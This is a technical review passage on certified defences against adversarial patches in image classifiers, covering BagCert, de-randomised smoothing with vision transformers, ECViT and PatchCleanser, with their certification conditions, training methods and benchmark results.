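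The general test, Condition 3.1, builds a worst-case grid of scores for each patch location l. It keeps the clean scores outside R(l) and, inside R(l), sets the true class's scores to 0 and every other class's scores to 1. The image is certified if the true class still has the highest total for every l.

No real patch can do more damage than this worst case. A patch cannot change any score outside R(l), and inside R(l) the true class still scores at least 0 and each rival at most 1. Since the aggregator is monotone, the true class's total is at least its worst-case total, and each rival's total is at most that rival's worst-case total.

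With a sum as the aggregator, the test becomes simpler. Let Δ be the true class's local score minus a rival's at a given position, so that Δ is 1, 0 or −1. In the worst case, Δ is −1 throughout R(l), which subtracts |R(l)| from the lead that the true class has elsewhere. Condition 3.2 therefore requires, for every rival and every location l,

sum of Δ outside R(l) > |R(l)|.

Clipped BagNet's test has the same form, but with 2|R(l)| on the right.

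Condition 3.3 ignores where the lead comes from. Let Rmax be the largest |R(l)| over all locations. The condition requires, for every rival,

sum of Δ over all positions > 2Rmax.

This is the test for a simple vote count. Levine and Feizi had used it for de-randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many small parts of a picture separately and takes a vote.

Any image that satisfies Condition 3.3 also satisfies Condition 3.2. Δ is at most 1, so the positions in R(l) contribute at most |R(l)| to the total lead. If the total is more than 2Rmax, the positions outside R(l) must contribute more than 2Rmax − |R(l)|, which is at least |R(l)|.

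An input can satisfy Condition 3.2 but fail Condition 3.3, as a small example from Metzen and Yatsura shows. A one-dimensional input has two classes and one possible patch location, where the patch can affect three positions. The true class leads by 5 in total, which is less than 2 × 3 = 6, so the input fails Condition 3.3. The three affected positions contribute 1 to the lead, and the others contribute 4. If the attacker turns all three positions against the true class, the lead is still 4 − 3 = 1, so the prediction is safe and Condition 3.2 certifies it.

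Condition 3.3 assumes that the true class was ahead of the rival class at every position the patch affects, so that its margin falls by 2 at each. The margin falls by only 1 where the two classes were level, and not at all where the rival was already ahead. The difference matters most for patches over the background, where the true class often has little lead.

Checking every location adds almost no computing time. The network runs only once per picture, and because the affected areas are rectangles, the program can store running totals of Δ and compute the sum over any rectangle from four of those totals. With the same networks and predictions, switching from Condition 3.3 to Condition 3.2 raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet.

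As with interval bound propagation (IBP), the test also works on a picture that may already carry a patch.

### Training through a step function

The last layer of the region scorer turns raw scores into local scores with a step function, which gives 1 for a raw score of zero or more and 0 otherwise. This prevents a few huge scores from deciding the result, as they can in an ordinary BagNet. However, the step function is flat on both sides of the jump, so a small change to a weight usually changes no local score. This makes training difficult, because training adjusts each weight according to the effect of such small changes.

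Metzen and Yatsura therefore use the real step to compute the scores, but when they compute the adjustments, they replace its slope with that of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a raw score of 0 and less than 0.01 at a raw score of 5, so training mostly adjusts scores close to 0, where the step switches.

Metzen and Yatsura also tried two smooth replacements for the step function, training each five times on CIFAR-10. A sigmoid allows each score to take any value between 0 and 1. One sigmoid run nearly matched the step function, but the other four became unstable early and ended at chance level. A softmax, which forces the scores at each position to add up to 1, trained reliably but reached lower clean and certified accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura think this constraint is too strict for small, ambiguous regions. For example, if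 a piece of fur fits two animals, the softmax has to split the score between them.

### A loss derived from the certificate

The training loss comes from Condition 3.3. Let D be the true class's total lead over its strongest rival and N the number of positions. If a patch can affect up to k positions, the picture passes when D is more than 2k. One could count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, but this would mean choosing the patch size before training. Metzen and Yatsura instead average over all values of k from 0 to some limit K. A correctly classified picture fails only for values of k from D/2 upwards, so its average is

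1 − min(D, 2K)/(2K).

Apart from constants, this is the same as minimising

−min(D/N, M), where M = 2K/N.

Training thus raises a picture's average lead per position until it reaches the margin M, then makes no further adjustment for that picture. For a misclassified picture, the true average would be 1 however far behind the true class was. The simplified formula's value still gets worse as D becomes more negative, so training can make progress on such pictures.

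Training BagCert takes much less computation than training with IBP because the loss depends only on the clean scores. Each training step needs one pass through the network per picture, with no patch locations to check. The loss also contains no interval bounds, so training does not have to restrict the weights to keep such bounds tight.

On ImageNet, the loss alone was not enough, because training with many classes tended to settle early on a network whose scores were nearly the same at all positions. This probably happened because D, the true class's lead over the highest-scoring of the 999 other classes, is almost always negative at first. The network can easily raise D to zero by giving all classes equal scores, without learning anything about the image.

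Metzen and Yatsura added a one-hot penalty to prevent this. It is the second-highest class's average score minus the highest class's, so minimising it widens the gap between the top two classes, whether or not the top class is correct. The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when one class scores 1 at every position and all the others score 0. They gave it the same weight as the main loss on ImageNet and did not use it on CIFAR-10.

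### Receptive field and margin

The CIFAR-10 networks have one initial 3×3 convolution and eight further blocks of layers. Their receptive fields range from 5×5 to 13×13, depending on how many of the blocks use 3×3 convolutions. The table shows what a 5×5 patch can affect in each network, the average lead per position that Condition 3.3 then requires, and the measured time to certify all 10,000 test images on one graphics card.

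| Receptive field | Positions affected | Share of grid | Average lead required | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 81 | 7.9% | 0.16 | 39.0 |
| 7×7 | 121 | 11.8% | 0.24 | 40.6 |
| 9×9 | 169 | 16.5% | 0.33 | 43.2 |
| 11×11 | 225 | 22.0% | 0.44 | 45.9 |
| 13×13 | 289 | 28.2% | 0.56 | 48.5 |

With a larger receptive field, each score depends on more of the picture, but the true class then needs a much larger lead, so the training margin M must also increase. With a 13×13 receptive field and M = 0.25, training stops raising a picture's lead at less than half of what Condition 3.3 requires.

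Metzen and Yatsura tried margins of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that smaller margins generally gave higher clean accuracy. This may be because, under the formula, every picture counts equally in training until it reaches the margin, and then stops counting. With a small margin, easy pictures soon reach it, so training can concentrate on those the network still gets wrong. With M = 1, a picture reaches the margin only if the true class leads at all 1,024 positions, so training keeps raising the lead on pictures that are already safe.

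The best compromise was a 7×7 receptive field with M = 0.5, which gave 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches. Setting M = 0.5 corresponds to a lead of 512, enough to withstand a patch that affects 256 positions, which is a 10×10 patch at this receptive field size. The same network was close to the best for every patch size tested and certified a useful share of pictures against 10×10 patches.

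Like Clipped BagNet, BagCert does not require choosing a mask, so the same network can be tested against patches of any shape. Its certified accuracy was at least 40% against rectangular patches of any proportions with an area of 24 pixels. Long, thin patches are harder to certify against because they overlap more receptive fields. A 24×1 patch can overlap 210 of them, compared with 120 for a 6×4 patch.

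### Does BagCert beat the earlier defences?

Metzen and Yatsura report that BagCert outperforms all earlier defences in certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A version of PatchGuard from March 2021, a month after the BagCert paper, reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. BagCert's clean ImageNet figure comes from *PatchCleanser*, for which Metzen and Yatsura supplied it because their code was not public.

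| Defence | CIFAR-10, 5×5 patch | ImageNet, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 47.8 / 30.3 | – |
| PatchGuard, ordinary training | 82.6 / 31.7 | 54.4 / 13.3 |
| PatchGuard, training with masks | 83.9 / 47.3 | 54.6 / 26.0 |
| BagCert | 86.0 / 60.0 | 45.3 / 22.9 |

On CIFAR-10, BagCert's lead of almost 13 points over PatchGuard probably understates the difference, because PatchGuard's certificates seem to cover only patches added after the images are enlarged, while BagCert works on the original 32×32 pixels. Against 2×2 patches, *PatchCleanser* lists a certified accuracy of 72.9% for BagCert and 63.8% for PatchGuard.

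Across patch sizes on ImageNet, BagCert certified more images than PatchGuard with ordinary training, but fewer than PatchGuard with mask training. BagCert certified 27.8% of images against 1% patches and 18.0% against 3% patches, compared with 32.3% and 19.7% for mask-trained PatchGuard. Both systems gained greatly from training designed for the certificate, so the comparison does not show that such training fails on ImageNet.

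BagCert's weakness on ImageNet is its clean accuracy. It certified 51% of the images it classified correctly, slightly more than PatchGuard's 48%, but it classified fewer correctly. An undefended BagNet-17 has the same 17×17 receptive field and a clean accuracy of 56.5%, 11 points higher than BagCert's, so the small receptive field cannot explain that gap.

Some of it may come from reducing every local score to 0 or 1, so that a region showing a spaniel's ear clearly counts no more than one with a vague patch of fur. Network size may also matter, since BagCert's ImageNet network has eight blocks and 512 final features per position, compared with 16 blocks and 2,048 features for BagNet-17. The margin is another possible cause. A 2% patch can affect 144 of the 3,136 positions, so Condition 3.3 requires an average lead of only 0.09, but the only margin Metzen and Yatsura report for ImageNet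 is 0.25. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require experiments that change one at a time.

BagCert certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in about 43 seconds and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about seven minutes. (The CIFAR-10 figure of 43.2 seconds is for the 7×7 network in the paper's text, but for the 9×9 network in its list of running times, where the 7×7 network took 40.6 seconds.) De-randomised smoothing with square views took 788 seconds on CIFAR-10. Under Condition 3.3, the two methods had almost the same trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, despite very different networks and training. Metzen and Yatsura suspect that both are close to the best that Condition 3.3 allows.

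*PatchCleanser* lists ImageNet run times of 14.0 milliseconds per image for BagCert and 44.2 for PatchGuard, which has to find and delete a window for each of the 1,000 classes.

### Masking the votes

Xiang and colleagues regard BagCert as an instance of their PatchGuard framework because it combines small receptive fields with a safe aggregation. Metzen and Yatsura suggest using PatchGuard's masking as BagCert's aggregator. When PatchGuard's threshold T is zero, the masking is monotone because deleting the highest-scoring window leaves the smallest sum that deleting any window could leave, and raising a score never lowers that sum. Condition 3.1 therefore applies. When T is above zero, raising a score can trigger a deletion that lowers the total, so the proof no longer works.

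Masking could certify more pictures from the same local scores. When votes are simply summed, a patch can give a rival class a vote at each of the |R(l)| positions it affects. Masking prevents that gain, but the true class loses the votes in its strongest remaining window. For a patch away from the edges of the picture, that window has |R(l)| positions, so the true class loses at most |R(l)| votes, and fewer if any of those positions voted against it. Every picture that Condition 3.2 certifies against such patches would therefore keep its certificate, and some others would gain one. Metzen and Yatsura left combining masking with BagCert, and designing a training loss for the combination, to future work.

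### An attack that limits the true robustness from above

To see how much the certificates might understate robustness, Metzen and Yatsura attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with 5×5 patches. Trying every location would have taken too long, so they used the certificate to choose one. For each picture, they picked the location and rival class with the smallest lead outside R(l), where a fully successful patch would do the most damage. They then adjusted the patch's pixels in 100 small steps to increase the loss. The true worst patch may lie elsewhere, so the accuracy they measured is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst patch.

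Across the networks, accuracy under this attack ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, while certified accuracy ranged from roughly 30% to 60%. For at least one network, the gap between the two must have been at least about 25 points. Chiang and colleagues found gaps of no more than 4.2 points for their IBP networks, though those networks had much lower accuracy.

Accuracy under attack tracked clean accuracy rather than certified accuracy, and it was highest at slightly larger receptive fields than those that gave the best certificates. Metzen and Yatsura suggest this is because a patch can usually flip the scores in the middle of R(l), but scores near the edge are much harder to flip because the patch covers only a small part of each receptive field there.

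With a 7×7 receptive field and a 5×5 patch, the outermost ring of R(l) contains 40 of the 121 positions. At each of these, the patch covers at most five of the 49 pixels in the receptive field, and at the corners only one. The certificate is nevertheless computed as if the attacker fully controlled all 121 scores. This overestimates the attacker's control more when receptive fields are larger, since the patch can cover about half of a 7×7 receptive field but only 15% of a 13×13 one.

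### Interval bounds inside the affected region

IBP could in principle narrow this gap. In a footnote, Metzen and Yatsura call 0 and 1 "trivial" bounds on the scores inside R(l) and suggest replacing them with interval bounds. For each patch location, the method would bound the raw scores as Chiang and colleagues did. If the true class's lower bound at some position is above zero, the patch cannot turn that score from 1 to 0, and if a rival's upper bound is below zero, the patch cannot turn its score from 0 to 1. For a given network, this cannot weaken the certificate, which already assumes the widest possible interval, 0 to 1, for each local score.

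The largest gains would probably come at the edge of R(l). Suppose the intervals proved that no patch could change the 40 scores in the outer ring of the 7×7 network. The attacker could then change scores at only 81 positions, as few as with a 5×5 receptive field, but each score would still depend on 7×7 pixels. The network could keep the clean accuracy of the larger receptive field while being no harder to certify than with the smaller one.

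It is less clear that the intervals would be tight enough. Even a single patched pixel at the corner of a receptive field can take any value from 0 to 1, and the intervals would widen through all eight blocks. Including the bounds in training would tighten them, but would also bring back the constraints on the weights that reduced the clean accuracy of Chiang and colleagues' networks so much. These constraints might be milder in BagCert, since the intervals would be useful even if they fixed only the scores at the edge.

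The method would also be slower than BagCert. For a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, it would have to bound up to 121 positions at each of 784 locations. This would take about as much arithmetic as 185 ordinary passes through the network, compared with 1,568 passes in a network where every patch can affect every feature. Computing intervals only for the locations that fail Condition 3.2 could save time.

No one appears to have published a test of this proposal.

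## De-randomised smoothing, from convolutional networks to vision transformers

BagCert uses the network's design to limit what each local score can depend on. De-randomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced a year earlier, limits the input instead. It blanks out everything except a narrow strip or small square of the picture, runs an ordinary network on what remains, and repeats this for every position. It then predicts the class with the most votes. The network can have any design, so researchers could later replace convolutional networks with vision transformers, which more than doubled the method's certified accuracy on ImageNet.

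### From random pixels to columns

The method grew out of randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Levine and Feizi had already built a defence of this kind against attackers who change scattered pixels, in which each copy kept only a few randomly chosen pixels. Their best MNIST version kept 45 of 784. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those pixels, so the defence could classify only a sample of the possible copies, and its certificates held with high probability rather than certainty.

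Random pixels are also a poor choice against a patch. In an 8×8 picture with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels have a 46% chance of including at least one patched pixel, whereas a 2×2 block overlaps the patch in only 16 of 64 positions, or 25%. A block is also easier to recognise than four scattered pixels. Levine and Feizi found that, on MNIST with 5×5 patches, the random-pixel defence certified at most 8.0% of digits, while strips one to two pixels wide certified around half.

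An image w pixels wide and h pixels high has only w possible columns of a given width, or w × h possible blocks of a given size, if those that run off one edge continue at the opposite one. That is few enough to classify them all, which makes the certificate certain and removes the allowance for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, classifying every column instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

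### The vote-lead test

Call a picture with only one column visible a view. The formula for how many BagNet features a patch can affect also works here, with the column's width s in place of the receptive field's and a spacing of one pixel. A patch of width m therefore touches m + s − 1 views. All other views are identical with and without the patch, so they keep their votes. As in any simple vote count, each view the patch touches can narrow the lead by at most two, so the prediction is safe if

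true class's votes − rival's votes > 2(m + s − 1)

for every rival. In a tie, the class with the lower number in the label list wins, so for such a class a lead of exactly 2(m + s − 1) is enough. For square blocks, the same argument applies in both directions, and the patch touches (m + s − 1)² views.

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, which gives 32 views. If each view is a column four pixels wide, a 5×5 patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 views, so the lead has to exceed 16, or equal 16 if the leading class wins ties. Suppose 23 views of a cat are classified as "cat", six as "dog" and three as other classes. At worst, the patch switches eight views from "cat" to "dog", and "cat" still wins by 15 to 14. If the counts are 22 and six, the worst case is a 14–14 tie, which "cat" wins because it comes before "dog" in the list of classes. If they are 21 and six, the image can't be certified.

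The next table shows how the column width affects the results on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches. Accuracies are percentages.

| Column width | Views touched | Lead to exceed | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 83.9 | 57.8 |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.5 | 53.0 |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3 | 46.7 |

Voting over columns one pixel wide classifies 72.6% of the pictures correctly. Wider columns keep improving clean accuracy, but beyond four pixels the lead in votes required to certify a prediction grows faster than the votes improve.

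These figures come from the first version of the paper. The published version gives 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy for the best setting, and Xiang and colleagues list 83.9% and 56.2%. De-randomised smoothing certified almost twice as many images as interval bound propagation (IBP), and its training took only about 2.5 GPU-hours. But on MNIST, IBP certified 60.4% of digits and de-randomised smoothing 52.4%.

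Each view votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, such as 0.3 when the scores add up to 1, so it can abstain or vote for several classes. On MNIST, where many columns are completely black, certified accuracy was 53.2% with the threshold and 22.2% when each view had to vote for exactly one class. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every column shows something, the difference was under one percentage point.

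### ImageNet with convolutional networks

Levine and Feizi used ImageNet pictures of 299×299 pixels, columns 25 pixels wide and patches of 42×42 pixels, again 2% of the picture. Such a patch touches 66 of the 299 views, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 132 votes to be certified. Xiang and colleagues list 44.4% clean and 14.0% certified accuracy, nearly the same as in the original paper. An undefended ResNet-50, the type of network that classified the views, has a clean accuracy of 76.1%.

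The vote-lead test ignores where the votes come from. PatchGuard's masking relies on the corrupted votes all being next to each other, and Xiang and colleagues tried it on the same columns with the same kind of network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for 2% patches and, on CIFAR-10, 5×5 patches.

| Aggregation | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
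| Vote | 44.4 / 14.0 | 92.1 / 79.1 | 83.9 / 56.2 |
| Masking | 43.6 / 15.7 | 92.1 / 79.9 | 84.6 / 57.7 |

Masking certified more images on all three datasets, but by less than two percentage points each time, because better counting could not make up for a network that often misclassified the columns.

Part of that weakness came from training. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that ResNets overfit badly when trained on columns. When training was stopped earlier, a ResNet-50 using 19-pixel-wide columns of 224×224 images reached 51.5% clean and 18.3% certified accuracy.

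Computing time is the other drawback. Xiang and colleagues measured 388 milliseconds per picture for de-randomised smoothing and 12 for a plain ResNet-50, about 33 times as long. This ratio understates the extra computation, probably because a graphics card can process many views of one picture at once, while a single ordinary picture leaves most of the card idle. Salman and colleagues timed batches of 1,024 pictures, which keep the card busy in both cases. A ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds without smoothing and 149.5 seconds with it, a ratio of 223, which is almost exactly the number of columns in a 224-pixel-wide picture.

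### Wide patches defeat columns

Everything so far assumes a square patch. In the BagCert paper, Metzen and Yatsura tested column smoothing on CIFAR-10 against patches of 24 pixels in other shapes, and certified accuracy fell close to zero for patches of 24×1 and 12×2 pixels (width first). The count of touched views explains why. With columns four pixels wide:

| Patch, width × height | Views touched, of 32 | Lead to exceed |
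|---|---|---|
| 1×24 | 4 | 8 |
| 4×6 | 7 | 14 |
| 12×2 | 15 | 30 |
| 24×1 | 27 | 54 |

No class can lead by more than 32 votes, so no picture can have a certificate against the 24×1 patch. The 12×2 patch requires an almost unanimous vote. A tall, thin patch is easier to defend against than a square, but the attacker chooses the shape. Metzen and Yatsura saw no reason for an attacker to keep to squares and did not accept column smoothing as a general patch defence.

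Square blocks treat width and height alike. On CIFAR-10, a 12×12 block shows about as many pixels as a four-pixel column (144 and 128), and a 5×5 patch touches a quarter of the views in both cases. Accuracy is also similar, at 86.4% clean and 55.7% certified for blocks and 83.9% and 57.8% for columns. But each picture has 1,024 blocks to classify instead of 32 columns, so certifying the 10,000 test pictures took 788 seconds with blocks and 28 with columns. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels has 50,176 blocks, far too many to classify with a ResNet.

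Neither version protects against faint changes to the whole image, which alter every view. Levine and Feizi tested such an attack on CIFAR-10 and found their model somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended one.

### Why vision transformers suit partial views

A vision transformer (ViT) divides the picture into small squares, typically 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, to which it adds a code for the square's position. Its layers use self-attention, which lets every token draw information from every other token, so even the first layer can relate the top of the picture to the bottom. A convolutional network builds up its receptive field over many layers, and when most of the picture is blank, most of what it processes in those layers is blank too.

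Salman and colleagues noticed that a ViT can process an image without its blank parts. Its input is a set of tokens, each carrying its own position, so one can leave out those that fall entirely in the hidden area. A 224×224 picture has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A column 19 pixels wide touches two or three columns of tokens, so only 28 or 42 of them remain. This saves a great deal of computation, because the computation for self-attention grows with the square of the number of tokens and that for the other main operations grows in proportion to it. Accuracy on the views hardly changes.

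They took publicly available networks pretrained on whole ImageNet pictures and trained them for 30 more passes through the data, showing one randomly placed column of each picture per pass. The table compares the resulting Smoothed ViTs with convolutional networks trained the same way. Columns are 19 pixels wide and patches are 32×32 pixels. Accuracies are percentages, and times are in seconds for 1,024 pictures.

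| Network | Weights (millions) | Undefended | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 79.7 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 81.7 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |

ViT-S certified 13 points more than the slightly larger ResNet-50 and ran over ten times as fast. These certificates are demanding. A 32×32 patch touches 50 of the 224 views, so the true class must lead by more than 100 votes, which means at least 163 to 61 if every view votes for either the true class or one rival.

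Some of the ResNet's deficit comes from the column width. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested it with 37-pixel columns, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, six points below the ViT. The ViT gained only about one point from wider columns in training.

Another comparison favours the convolutional network. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) smoothed a ResNeXt-101, which has about as many weights as ViT-B, and trained both for 120 passes over the training data. With 37-pixel columns, their clean accuracy was almost the same (74.9% and 74.7%), but the ResNeXt certified 36.7% of pictures and the ViT 31.9%. The accuracy advantage of transformers therefore depends on how they are trained. Their speed advantage is more reliable, since the ViT took 137 seconds per 1,024 pictures even without leaving out any tokens,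 while the ResNeXt took 568.

### Fewer and wider columns

Classifying only every tenth column saves more time. The patch then touches about (m + s − 1)/10 views, rounded up, so both the number of votes and the required lead fall by a factor of about ten. For ViT-B, this cut the time from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds per 1,024 pictures, which is less than five times what an undefended ResNet-50 takes. Clean accuracy fell by one point, to 68.3%, and certified accuracy by 1.4 points, to 36.9%.

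A 23×23 patch, 1% of the picture, gives 41/10, which rounds up to five views, and a 32×32 patch gives 50/10, which is also five. ViT-B therefore certified 36.9% against both patches, although it had certified 43.8% against the smaller one when using every column.

Widening the columns improves clean accuracy on ImageNet with little loss of certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues tested a ViT-B trained on 19-pixel columns with 37-pixel ones. The required lead rose from 100 to 136 votes, yet certified accuracy stayed at 38.2% while clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, evidently because more of the wider views voted for the right class. On CIFAR-10, however, certified accuracy falls steeply with columns wider than four pixels.

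Transformers with column smoothing are also weak against wide patches. A 64×16 patch has as many pixels as a 32×32 one but touches 82 of the 19-pixel columns instead of 50. A 128×8 patch touches 146, well over half, so no certificate is possible. Leaving out tokens and skipping positions makes block smoothing computationally practical. With 75×75 blocks at every tenth position in each direction, a smoothed ViT-S took only 2.8 times as long as an undefended ResNet-50. But block smoothing on ViT-B certified up to five percentage points fewer images against square patches than column smoothing, even after Salman and colleagues had searched for the best block size and spacing.

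### ECViT: learning to fill in the hidden parts

Chen and colleagues changed the training. Their ECViT learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the picture as well as to name the object. Going directly from a thin column to the whole picture would be too hard, so the task gets harder in three stages:

- The network sees about 60% of the picture and reconstructs all of it.
- It sees a band covering 30% and reconstructs the 60% around that band.
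- It sees only a column of the final width and reconstructs the 30% around it.

The network predicts compact codes rather than exact pixels. A separate pretrained network computes these codes from the full image. After the three stages, ECViT trains on columns alone. All rows in the next table use ViT-B, 37-pixel columns, 32×32 patches and the same total number of passes through the data.

| Training | Clean | Certified |
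|---|---|---|
| Columns only | 74.7 | 31.9 |
| First stage, then columns | 78.0 | 38.8 |
| First two stages, then columns | 78.4 | 40.7 |
| All three stages, then columns | 78.6 | 41.7 |

The first stage seems to bring most of the gain, but the reconstruction may not account for all of that gain, because the last three rows, unlike the first, also leave out the blank tokens. Certified accuracy rose by three points from one stage to three, where only the training differs.

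ECViT places several columns side by side and restricts self-attention to tokens within the same column, so one pass classifies several columns. With 37-pixel columns, it needs 37 passes instead of 224. The measured time fell from 137 to 40.5 seconds per 1,024 images.

The same ECViT can be tested against patches of any size. It still certified about 17% of ImageNet images against patches covering 10% of the image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates assume square patches.

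On CIFAR-10, ECViT's best version had 93.5% clean accuracy and 76.4% certified accuracy against 4×4 patches. Smoothed ViT-B reached 90.8% and 67.6%. Both papers compare these results with 56.2% for Levine and Feizi's method and 57.7% for PatchGuard with masked columns, but Xiang and colleagues' original table lists those two figures for 5×5 patches, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

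### ViP and CrossCert

Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP* (2022), treat recovery and detection in one framework built on vision transformers. For recovery, they report about two points more certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier methods at all patch sizes. They credit this gain to recent progress in self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. CrossCert (2024) detects attacks by comparing the answers of two recovery defences, one of which is a voting defence that also works by itself.

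Zhou and colleagues tabulated the ImageNet results of voting defences for 32×32 patches. The table below adds ECViT and the approximate clean accuracy of each defence's network without smoothing. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Clean | Certified | Network without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT | 69.3 | 38.3 | 81.7 |
| ViP | 70.8 | 41.4 | – |
| CrossCert's voting defence | 71.4 | 41.2 | about 81.5 |
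| ECViT | 78.6 | 41.7 | – |

The 81.5% figure for CrossCert is an estimate. Zhou and colleagues ran two masking-based defences on the same network, and these classified 81.3% and 81.4% of clean pictures correctly, so the undefended network is probably about as accurate. If ViP started from a similar network, it lost around 11 points. Chen and colleagues compare ECViT only with an ordinary ResNet-101. It would lose about three points compared with Salman and colleagues' undefended ViT-B, but the two may have started from different weights.

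Like the tests for IBP and BagCert, the vote-lead test also works on a picture that may already carry a patch. The label can still be wrong, since the certificate only guarantees that the patch did not change it. For every patched version of a picture to pass, the original needs twice the usual lead, because the patch may use up half of it. With 19-pixel columns, that lead is more than 200 of the 224 votes. Zhou and colleagues found that CrossCert's voting defence could give the ordinary guarantee for 41.2% of ImageNet pictures, and for 12.1% could also guarantee that every patched version would pass.

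### What the clean loss consists of

Smoothing lowers accuracy on images without a patch because it classifies them by vote too. The drop is 12.4 points for Smoothed ViT and about ten for CrossCert's voting defence.

Much of this loss comes from how little each view shows. A 19-pixel column is 8.5% of the picture. One view may contain a dog's ear and another its tail, but each view is classified separately, so the vote cannot use the dog's overall shape. Smoothed ViT also counts a vote from every column, even one that shows only grass, and gives them all equal weight. Widening the columns to 37 pixels, without retraining, cut ViT-B's loss from 12.4 to 8.5 points, so the narrower columns were responsible for at least 3.9 points.

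Training accounts for another part of the lost accuracy. ECViT and the plainly trained ViT-B both used 37-pixel columns, but ECViT's clean accuracy was 3.9 points higher, so ordinary training had left some of the evidence in the columns unused. The choice of network also matters. With the same columns and training as ViT-B, the ResNet-50 lost 24.7 points, twice as much.

The published experiments do not show how much of the remaining loss comes from narrow views and how much from equal votes. A certificate does not require a loss this large. The masking-based defences that Zhou and colleagues ran on CrossCert's network kept about ten more points of clean accuracy, because they hide only a small part of the picture at a time.

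## Masking the input of an unrestricted classifier: PatchCleanser and its successors

The defences described so far either restrict how a network combines information or show it only fragments of the picture, and they lose about three to forty points of clean accuracy. *PatchCleanser* leaves the classifier unrestricted. It covers one part of the picture at a time with a blank mask, classifies each masked copy and compares the labels. Its results show how much of that loss is necessary for a guarantee.

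### Two rounds of masks

At least one mask has to cover the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. Along one side of the picture, let neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and let the patch be p pixels wide. Masks of width

m = p + s − 1

are wide enough, because a patch that sticks out past the end of one mask starts no earlier than the next mask does. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture, six masks per side start 33 pixels apart (the last two slightly closer) and are 64 pixels wide. In two dimensions, this makes 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

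PatchCleanser then takes up to three steps:

1. Classify the picture once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all these two-masked copies get the same label, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

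A picture of a dog usually still looks like a dog with one mask on it, so most clean pictures need only the first step. On an attacked picture, the classifier may give the attacker's label under every mask that misses the patch and the true label under the one that covers it. The second step checks whether a mask that leads to a different label from the others has covered a patch.

### Why two correct masks are enough

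PatchCleanser is guaranteed to recover the correct label if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may be the same mask twice, so the condition also covers each mask on its own.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such a picture, and let M be a mask that covers it. Any copy that includes M shows no patched pixels. It is identical to the same copy of the clean picture, so the classifier labels it correctly. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

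- Step 1 returns a label only if all the masks agree on it, and M gives the right one.
- Step 2 returns a label only if all 36 second masks agree on it. One of them is M, which again gives the right label.
- Step 3 could return a wrong label only if that label was the most common in step 1. But M would then have been a dissenting mask in step 2. Every copy that includes M gets the right label, so M would have passed the test, and PatchCleanser would have returned the right label before reaching step 3.

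Certifying an image requires checking all 666 distinct pairs of masks. The proof holds regardless of how the classifier works internally, even if the attacker can choose the label of every masked copy in which part of the patch is visible.

### Clean accuracy with little loss

The table gives ImageNet results in per cent for 32×32 patches. ResMLP is a network that combines information across the image using only fully connected layers.

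| Network | Undefended | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.4 | 53.8 |

The guarantee lowers clean accuracy by less than one point with each network, so certified recovery does not require a large loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The loss is small because PatchCleanser mislabels a clean picture only if the classifier gets it wrong under most masks or if a wrong label stays the same under all 36 second masks.

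ViT-B's certified accuracy is still about 22 points below its clean accuracy. Two masks can cover up to 16% of the picture, eight times the area of the patch, and may hide a small object completely. Some classes are also much harder to certify than others. PatchCleanser certified every test picture of a hamster but only 4% of those of an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed.

Most of those 22 points seem to reflect real weakness in the defence rather than a loose proof. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 63.6% and classified 69.9% correctly under an attack designed for the undefended network. The certificate therefore understated robust accuracy by at most about six points in that sample.

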